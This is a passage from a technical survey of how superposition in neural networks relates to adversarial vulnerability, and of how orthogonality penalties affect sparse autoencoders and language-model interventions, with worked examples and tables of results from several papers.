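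### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to change the output for feature i in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. Before the bias and ReLU, that output is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. If the directions wⱼ are orthogonal, the attacker has to change xᵢ. If they overlap, the attacker can slightly raise every feature whose direction has a positive dot product with wᵢ and slightly lower every feature whose dot product is negative, so that the effects add up.

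Let δ be the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. If the directions have length one, the attacker can move the reading by at most

δ√(1 + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

where the sum covers all the other features. For n directions spread evenly over m dimensions, this equals δ√(n/m), compared with δ if nothing overlaps.

In the earlier example with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, every pair of directions had an overlap of 0.095. If an attacker changes 999 of the features by about 0.003 each, a change with a total length of 0.1, the reading of the remaining feature moves by 0.3. The bias of −0.19 cancels the interference from any single active feature, but it is too small to cancel a shift of 0.3, so the output shows a feature that is absent. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by only 0.01, so a network can tolerate random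 noise well and still be easy to attack.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training toy networks on features of different sparsity and attacking them with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The squared error of a single reading in the calculation above also closely tracks that number.

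Superposition wasn't the only difference between the networks, because changing the sparsity also changed the data. Ordinary attacks, which follow the gradient of the loss, often failed on very sparse features because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and gave no gradient, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

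### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, with features active on 10% to 100% of inputs. They added a little noise before following the gradient, which avoids the problem of inactive ReLUs. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable.

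They then changed robustness and measured superposition. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, here in equal parts. At a given sparsity, this training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect, but they needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition completely.

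Contrary to the general trend, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis leave the reason open. It may be that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU sets one of the two to zero because their readings have opposite signs. Opposite directions have a dot product of −1, the most extreme overlap possible, so a rule that limited the overlap between any two features would forbid an arrangement that is comparatively hard to attack.

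The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so robustness seems to depend on how the features overlap as well as how much they overlap.

### How correlations shape attacks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which changes an attacker should make. Their toy network receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, compresses them into m dimensions and has to name the class with the most total evidence. To make it answer class b instead of class a, the best attack changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to

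w_c · (w_b − w_a)

For example, suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 has the direction (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with the attack direction is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −1.41, and the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1.

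Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched those predicted by this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of zero.

The formula also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Rotating all the directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

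They also varied how many classes had to share each dimension, and measured how often the network was still right under attack:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without superposition, because it brings the two leading classes closer together. But this can't explain most of the decline. With six classes in two dimensions, the network was right 31% of the time, compared with 92% for five classes in five dimensions.

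When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing which class really had the most evidence. Shi and colleagues point out that the network in this test had enough dimensions for all its classes. The result doesn't show what would happen if we imposed orthogonality on a network with more features than dimensions.

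In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction orthogonal to those of all the other classes during training. Attacks between the other classes left the evidence for this class unchanged. But the other classes had one fewer dimension to share and could still interfere with each other.

### Less overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They compressed the activations to between two and ten dimensions just before the final layer. The attacks changed each color value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

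| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap between class directions strongly influenced what the attacks looked like. With two dimensions, it predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.16 with ten dimensions.

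But reducing the overlap to a fifth barely improved accuracy under attack. With two dimensions, the network still correctly classified about 20% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. With ten, it correctly classified only 15% of them. When there was less interference in the final layer, the attacks apparently succeeded in other ways.

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of reduced capacity. As the bottleneck tightened, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Overlap was measured only in the final layer, and features in the twelve layers before it may have interfered too.

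Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They could not change superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. At a given sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer features and less interference should make activations easier to reconstruct.

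There is at least one other explanation, although they say they can think of none. If a robust network's activations varied along fewer directions, an autoencoder could reconstruct them more easily even if the original network had no superposition. Shi and colleagues also caution that untested factors could affect the reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack increased the average number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. One would expect this increase if attacks add up many small interferences. But a weaker attack raised the average only to 128, and an autoencoder may simply need more features to describe unfamiliar activations.

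### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition, which suggests that robustness doesn't require less of it.

They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate the share pᵢ of the total activation that each of its features accounts for over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

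F = exp(H(p))

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares. If five features have equal shares, F is 5. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons.

The measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights of 100 toy networks that stored 20 features in five neurons. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to adversarially trained image classifiers of different sizes. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied how many classes the smaller networks had to distinguish.

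With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features (F) to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it reduced F by up to 60%, most strongly in early layers. Single-layer networks with eight neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers grew to as much as four times its original value. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

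Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding defensive features, whereas one without it has to discard features. This explanation fits the overall pattern, but they did not identify any of the added features, and some results don't fit. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased F, but stronger training then reduced it.

An increase in F also doesn't have to mean more overlap. A wide network on an easy task may start with far fewer effective features than neurons, so F could double while F/N stays below 1, and the network wouldn't need superposition to store the additional features. The result for ResNet-18 doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis either, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would expect such a hard task to reduce the number of features.

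### How far the measure depends on the autoencoder

F is calculated from how the autoencoder uses its features, so it depends on the autoencoder's training. Bereska and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoder's dictionary from half to 16 times the width of a layer. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or 1, F leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into several. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed features altogether. The researchers therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings.

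Even identical settings may not make the comparison fair, because adversarial training can change the size of a network's activations. The autoencoder minimizes its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to its own activations. If the network's activations double in size, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the same setting acts like a penalty half as strong. This could increase F. Gorton and Lewis standardized the network's activations before training the autoencoder to reduce such effects.

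The measure also gives little weight to rare features. In one layer of a small Pythia language model, about 21,000 autoencoder features were active on at least some of the text, but F was only 5,600. Superposition stores rare features with the least interference, and a network could lose many of them without much change in F.

Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. On a small logic task, dropout reduced F by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks, and also reduced accuracy. They suggest that a network protects each feature by spreading copies across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

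Some networks suddenly improve on new examples long after they have memorized the training data, which is called grokking. In a network learning to add numbers modulo 53, F fell sharply just as this happened. The network may have replaced many memorized answers with a compact rule. The result comes from a single training run on a task that has such a rule, so it's weak evidence that fewer features help generalization elsewhere.

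### Robustness through lost features

Adversarial training can reduce superposition without separating features any better, if the network stores fewer features as a result. Elimadi tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), using the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. At each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, adversarial training made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, even though all the features were equally strong and frequent.

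Elimadi then multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stand in for what Andrew Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features in 2019, which help with ordinary inputs but are easy for an attacker to disrupt. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly these 70 features at every sparsity level. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

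The setup makes this outcome very likely. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, or 10% of the average input's length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can easily erase or fake one. Dropping a weak feature also adds little error, because a feature with a thirtieth of the strength contributes only about 1/900 as much squared error. In a real network, a weak signal might matter a great deal, as a faint sign of deception would. Elimadi also notes that both kinds of network represented every feature at sparsities of 98% and above, so very rare features may behave differently.

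Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension from 5 to 1.5, but it did so by discarding features. The 30 remaining features still don't fit into 20 dimensions without overlap.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept ones did. This claim is less secure because the paper's formula, as written, adds up interference between hidden dimensions instead of between features. The matrix W has 20 rows for the dimensions and 100 columns for the features, so the dot products between features are in WᵀW. The formula uses WWᵀ, so it gives 20 totals instead of one for each of the 100 features.

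The formula may be a slip, since the text describes a total for each column. But positive and negative overlaps can also cancel in that total. And a dropped feature's vector is by definition shorter than 0.01, so scaling it up to length one may mostly amplify leftover noise from training. These problems don't affect the count of dropped features.

### Noise, wrong labels and few examples

Robustness can also mean learning well from poor data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether monosemantic features help with this. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabeled images and made its features more monosemantic in two ways. The first allowed only non-negative outputs during training, which makes most of them zero. The second left the network unchanged and passed its outputs through a sparse autoencoder.

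They then trained linear classifiers on the features after changing some of the labels at random. The results for 100 classes of ImageNet photos were:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative training | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

Monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy when the training labels were clean and improved it a lot when most were wrong. A network can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label for each class is about eleven times as common as any other. Monosemantic features also made classification more accurate on noisy images, and the advantage grew with the noise.

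The benefit seems to come from less overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labeled images, the non-negative version fit the training images less closely but did 3.9 percentage points better on new ones.

The researchers tried a similar method on a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and inserted ReLUs to make the add-on's activations sparse. After training on movie reviews, the model's average harm score was 3.5, compared with 7.9 for ordinary LoRA, and it classified reviews slightly better. After training on general instructions, the two methods had nearly the same harm score, 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured how sparse the add-on's activations were, but this doesn't show whether the model's features became more monosemantic.

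These experiments don't show that overlap was the problem. The sparse autoencoder improved accuracy when labels were wrong, even though the network kept whatever superposition it had. Giving the classifier a sparse description of each image may be enough to produce the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested random noise but not adversarial attacks, and a network can handle one much better than the other.

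They do offer a theoretical argument about superposition. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, x₁ and x₂, and we want to know which is stronger. It can store x₁ alone or the difference x₁ − x₂. They prove that the difference separates the two answers better when the labels are clean, but that x₁ alone is better when at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

This result depends on the measure of separation, which divides the distance between the average values for the two answers by the product of the two standard deviations. Halving a feature therefore doubles its score, though it shouldn't, because a linear classifier could undo the halving by doubling its weight. Squaring the distance removes the effect of scale, and x₁ − x₂ then stays ahead of x₁ at every noise level below 50%. This makes sense because the sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the right answer, while x₁ alone often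 doesn't. In a larger toy network with 40 features in 20 dimensions, monosemantic features did perform better under noise. But each feature was active 80% of the time, and superposition is most useful when features are active much less often.

### Has orthogonality itself been shown to help?

In toy models, removing the overlap between features removes one way to attack the network. But no one has yet shown that making features orthogonal makes a larger network more robust. Each test also changed something else, such as the sparsity of the data, the width of the network or the number of features it kept. Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by limiting superposition through the network's design and then measuring robustness.

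Such a test should measure total error under attack, because a network can be hard to attack and still perform badly. In the example with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, orthogonal storage has an average squared error of 1.2 before anyone attacks it, since it drops 900 features. With equal overlaps, the error under an attack of length δ is at most

(0.19 + 10δ)²

which stays below 1.2 for attacks of up to 0.09, or 9% of the average input's length. Against weak attacks, the network with superposition is therefore more accurate even in the worst case. Orthogonal storage could be better against stronger ones.

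Protecting only a few features would use much less of the network's capacity. If one feature in this example is at right angles to all the others, an attacker can move its reading by at most δ instead of 3.2δ. The other 999 features then share 99 dimensions, so the number of features per dimension rises only from 10 to 10.1. Protecting 50 features would raise it to 19. Protection could be worthwhile for a concept that a safety monitor has to read reliably, although an attacker could still look for an input that makes earlier layers activate the protected feature itself.

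## What do sparse autoencoders show about orthogonality?

Some of the evidence on robustness came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a network's activations without changing the network. Researchers can make an SAE's directions nearly orthogonal with little downside, and this corrects some errors in the description. But the network's own features overlap as much as before, and a more orthogonal description isn't always more accurate.

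### How an SAE describes activations

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into strengths for a long list of units called latents. Each latent has a direction dᵢ in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training determines the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ, and the biases aᵢ and c. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues minimized

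‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many latents. The resulting SAEs used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. TopK SAEs have no second term and keep only the K strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of K latents per input across a batch. The average number of active latents is called L0.

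Neither objective depends on how the model uses its activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether their latents capture the model's computations.

### Separating the description or the network

Suppose a model represents two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, and we describe its activations with an orthogonal dictionary, (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only the second feature is active, with a strength of 1, the latents have strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction is perfect, but the first latent is active even though the first feature is absent.

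Whether this is a mistake depends on what the features mean. If they are "animal" and "mammal", the description is sensible, because the second latent isolates what distinguishes mammals from other animals. If they are unrelated, like marine biology and abstract algebra, the first latent falsely indicates marine biology. The geometry and the reconstruction error are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which description is right.

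The model also keeps using its original directions, whatever dictionary we choose. If a later layer reads marine biology along (1, 0), every mention of algebra still disturbs that reading. For an orthogonal dictionary to describe the directions the model uses, we would have to change the model, as Miller and colleagues do when they adapt a language model to a fixed dictionary.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

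The best reason to penalize overlap in a dictionary is to reduce an error called feature absorption. For example, an SAE may have a latent that is active on words starting with "E" except "elephant", which has its own latent.

The sparsity term explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with E" and e the direction for elephants, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation for "elephant" is then s + e. An SAE with separate latents for s and e uses both to reconstruct it, at a total strength of 2. If the elephant latent instead points along (s + e)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone, at a strength of 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct "elephant" perfectly, but the second is sparser. The encoder can keep the general latent inactive by taking the dot product of the activation with s − e, which is 0 for "elephant" and 1 for other words starting with "E".

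In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured absorption on the task of identifying a token's first letter, where they knew the right answer for every token. They found absorption in SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels, and concluded that adjusting these settings would not solve the problem. Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which a latent for mathematics in a small SAE becomes separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Splitting can be harmless, but absorption leaves gaps in a latent that looks reliable. For example, a latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent had absorbed it.

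A related error is feature composition, in which an SAE has one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square". In both cases, the combined latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of its parts, so a penalty on cosine similarity should discourage it.

### The orthogonal SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added such a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. For each latent, they find the most similar other latent, square the cosine similarity and average the result over all latents:

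average over i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

Comparing every pair of the 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons per training step. Korznikov and colleagues therefore divided the latents at random into eight groups at each step and compared only latents in the same group. Any two latents were still in the same group about once every eight steps. When they also applied the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, training took 11% longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. With 64 groups, it took only 4% longer.

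The penalty doesn't enforce strict orthogonality. It takes the largest cosine similarity before dropping the sign, so it doesn't penalize two latents for pointing in opposite directions.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 active latents, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. The results for layer 20 also include a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activations both from its first few latents alone and from successively larger groups. This pushes general concepts into the first latents, which must reconstruct the activations without the more specific ones.

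| SAE | Variance explained | Average cosine with the most similar latent | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |

The penalty barely affected reconstruction. In layer 12, replacing the activations with a BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction raised Gemma's prediction loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312. With OrtSAE the loss was 2.5319, so orthogonality made the increase only about 1% larger. On Llama-3-8B, absorption fell from 0.148 to 0.070 and the variance explained from 0.769 to 0.762.

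Less absorption is a real improvement, because the test compares latents with known properties of words. But the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than OrtSAE even though its directions were less orthogonal. Overlap seems to be more a result of absorption than its cause, and training the general latents to work alone addresses the cause more directly.

The composition score is weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues calculate it by training a second SAE, a quarter of the size, to rebuild each dictionary direction from about four parts. Random directions would also be hard to rebuild this way, so a penalty that spreads directions out will improve the score whether or not the latents become more meaningful. The same problem affects the finding that 9% of OrtSAE's latents were unlike anything in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents were unlike anything in OrtSAE.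 A latent counted as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.09, so a random direction would count as unique.

A language model could, however, describe OrtSAE's latents about as well as those of the other SAEs, and some of them divide broader latents sensibly. For example, a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" was nearly the sum of an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for titles and royalty.

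The most relevant test of isolated interventions is RAVEL, which changes one attribute of a city, such as its country, and checks whether other attributes stay the same. OrtSAE did about as well as the other two SAEs, so a threefold reduction in the dictionary's overlap did not make changes to the model noticeably more isolated on this test. OrtSAE was better than BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations, such as a classifier's reliance on gender when it predicts someone's profession, but the Matryoshka SAE was better still.

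### Wrong latents from orthogonal features

An SAE can mix features even if they are orthogonal in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created artificial activations from five mutually orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated.

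With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialized another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature's direction. This component was negative when they changed the correlations to −0.4, and the latents did not mix features when the features were uncorrelated.

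A likely explanation is that the SAE uses correlations to estimate features it has no latents left to represent. At a correlation of +0.4, the first feature is present in 64% of the inputs that contain one of the others, compared with 40% overall, so adding a little of the first feature whenever another is active improves the reconstruction on average. At −0.4, it is present in only 16% of them, so subtracting a little helps instead. Most concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "minus Harry Potter".

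They also work through a small example by hand. Two features at right angles have a strength of 1 whenever they are active. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The SAE may use only one latent per input. If its latents match the features, it misses the second feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along a mixture of 60% of the first feature and 40% of the second, the error rises from 0 to 0.308 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.077 when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.154.

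This calculation holds the second latent fixed. If that latent can also change, the SAE can reach zero error by using one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both. This solution is absorption, because the second feature never occurs without the first here, just as "elephant" never occurs without "starts with E".

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five latents had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary with all the correct directions had 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary.

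An orthogonality penalty would help in these examples, because the true directions are orthogonal and mixing makes the latents overlap. In the toy models, the average overlap between latents was lowest when L0 was correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this pattern to estimate the correct L0 in language models, and they get about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues tested OrtSAE on the same layer with an L0 of 25 to 130. If this estimate is right, OrtSAE was counteracting mixing that a higher L0 might have prevented. Overlap also stops being a useful warning sign once training penalizes it directly.

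### Different dictionaries for the same model

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

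Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single SAE probably misses many meaningful features. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, like those of Templeton and colleagues, had more latents in common than TopK SAEs did. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

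In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others could replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. They also trained SAEs on the dictionary directions themselves, which is the method behind OrtSAE's composition score. In their earlier forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, energy and words starting with "E".

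This doesn't prove that models lack a basic set of features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered more stable features as they grew in two embedding models. That is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because the number of shared latents can grow while the fraction of the dictionary they make up shrinks. But as long as dictionaries differ this much, a researcher who wants to make a model's features orthogonal first has to decide which features those are.

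### When low overlap guarantees a unique description

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, pass on an argument for nearly orthogonal dictionaries: there are infinitely many ways to break up an activation, and without near-orthogonality we may not recover the true one. A classical theorem, proved by David Donoho and Michael Elad in 2003, makes part of this precise. Let μ be the largest dot product between any two directions in a dictionary, ignoring its sign. If an activation is a combination of k directions, and

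k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other combination of k or fewer directions gives the same activation.

To see why, suppose there were two such combinations. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The other directions would have to cancel the contribution of the one with the largest coefficient, C. There are at most 2k − 1 of them, and each can cancel at most μC, so μ(2k − 1) would have to be at least 1, which contradicts the condition. Uniqueness can fail when the condition doesn't hold, as in the elephant example. If a dictionary contains s, e and (s + e)/√2, then μ is 0.71 and the theorem covers only one active latent. The activation s + e then has two descriptions, one using s and e and the other using only the third direction.

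The theorem guarantees uniqueness only when few latents are active. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ at 0.020 or more, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active latents even for an ideal dictionary. In OrtSAE's dictionary for layer 20, the average latent has a neighbor with a cosine similarity of 0.112, which limits the guarantee to four active latents, although the SAE uses 70. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, most combinations may still be unique far beyond this limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite later work on a weaker guarantee that allows k to grow with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

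The guarantee also depends on the largest overlap between any two latents. Miller and colleagues reduce self-coherence, which is an average over two billion pairs of latents, so a few nearly identical pairs hardly change it. OrtSAE penalizes each latent's overlap with its closest neighbor, which is better suited to finding such pairs.

Most importantly, the theorem assumes that we already have the right dictionary. In an m-dimensional space, any set of m orthogonal directions describes every point in exactly one way. Rotating the set also gives every point a unique description, but a different one. The model's own features are easier to identify if they have low coherence, but a dictionary that is forced to have low coherence can give unique descriptions that are wrong.

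### Tests with known features

Researchers can check SAEs directly if they create the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. The features are correlated, and most belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The average feature has an overlap of 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce about the same overlap in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

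They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector has no misses or false alarms. A Matryoshka SAE scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features scored 0.974. The comparison favors the classifiers, but it shows that this much overlap doesn't prevent an accurate linear readout. It also shows that the uniqueness theorem is conservative, since at an overlap of 0.15 it covers at most three active features.

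Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which lowers the typical largest overlap between random directions from about 0.25 to 0.1. More overlap worsened reconstruction for every kind of SAE except the Matching Pursuit SAE. Changing the strength of the correlations had a smaller effect. Stronger correlations improved most SAEs' reconstructions but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected if the SAEs were mixing correlated features.

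Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed the exception, the Matching Pursuit SAE, around a milder form of orthogonality in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, then repeats this on the remainder. Each remainder is at right angles to the latent just subtracted. The aim is to separate levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", while allowing overlap within a level. On the synthetic data, this SAE reconstructed activations better when there was more overlap, but its latents matched the true features less well. Apparently, crowding more directions together made it easier to reconstruct an activation from the wrong latents.

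A language model could be harder to describe, since these features are linear by construction. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the exact scores may not carry over. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages latents to mix features even without overlap. Still, someone who wants to monitor one known concept and has labeled examples may do better with a linear classifier than with an SAE, orthogonal or not.

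## What happens when a trained language model is pushed towards orthogonal features?

An orthogonal dictionary changes only how we describe a language model, unless the model is made to use the dictionary. Miller and colleagues trained a model to use one. The model's math scores barely changed and some edits worked better, but the tests could have missed several kinds of damage. Other researchers disagree about whether making concepts more separate benefits language models, though most of their experiments did not measure the overlap between features.

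### Fitting Gemma to a fixed dictionary

Miller and colleagues started with Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, and an existing SAE for its residual stream after layer 13. The SAE had 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions and kept only the 20 strongest for each token. They first trained the SAE further to minimize

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ(dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum covers pairs of different latents. They used four values of λ: 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. To save computation, each training step compared only 1,024 randomly chosen latents. A given pair therefore came up about once in 4,100 steps, or roughly six times in the whole run if each of the four GPUs processed four examples per step.

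They then froze the dictionary and inserted the SAE into the model, so that the later layers received only its reconstruction. They used LoRA to adapt the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder. For each of the two stages, they trained for one pass through MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 math problems with worked solutions.

A larger λ reduced the overlap between latents, and the latents that Miller and colleagues examined kept their meanings. For example, the same latent stood for "Mike" at every λ. When a language model had to match a latent's description to one of five text snippets, it was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between the four SAEs.

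### How overlap limits an intervention

Miller and colleagues also prove that low overlap limits the side effects of an intervention. Suppose the model stores n features as x = Dz, where z lists their true strengths, and reads them back with plain dot products. As with steering, raising feature j by δ wrongly shifts the reading of every other feature k by δ(dₖ · dⱼ). A matrix A then turns the readings into output scores, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

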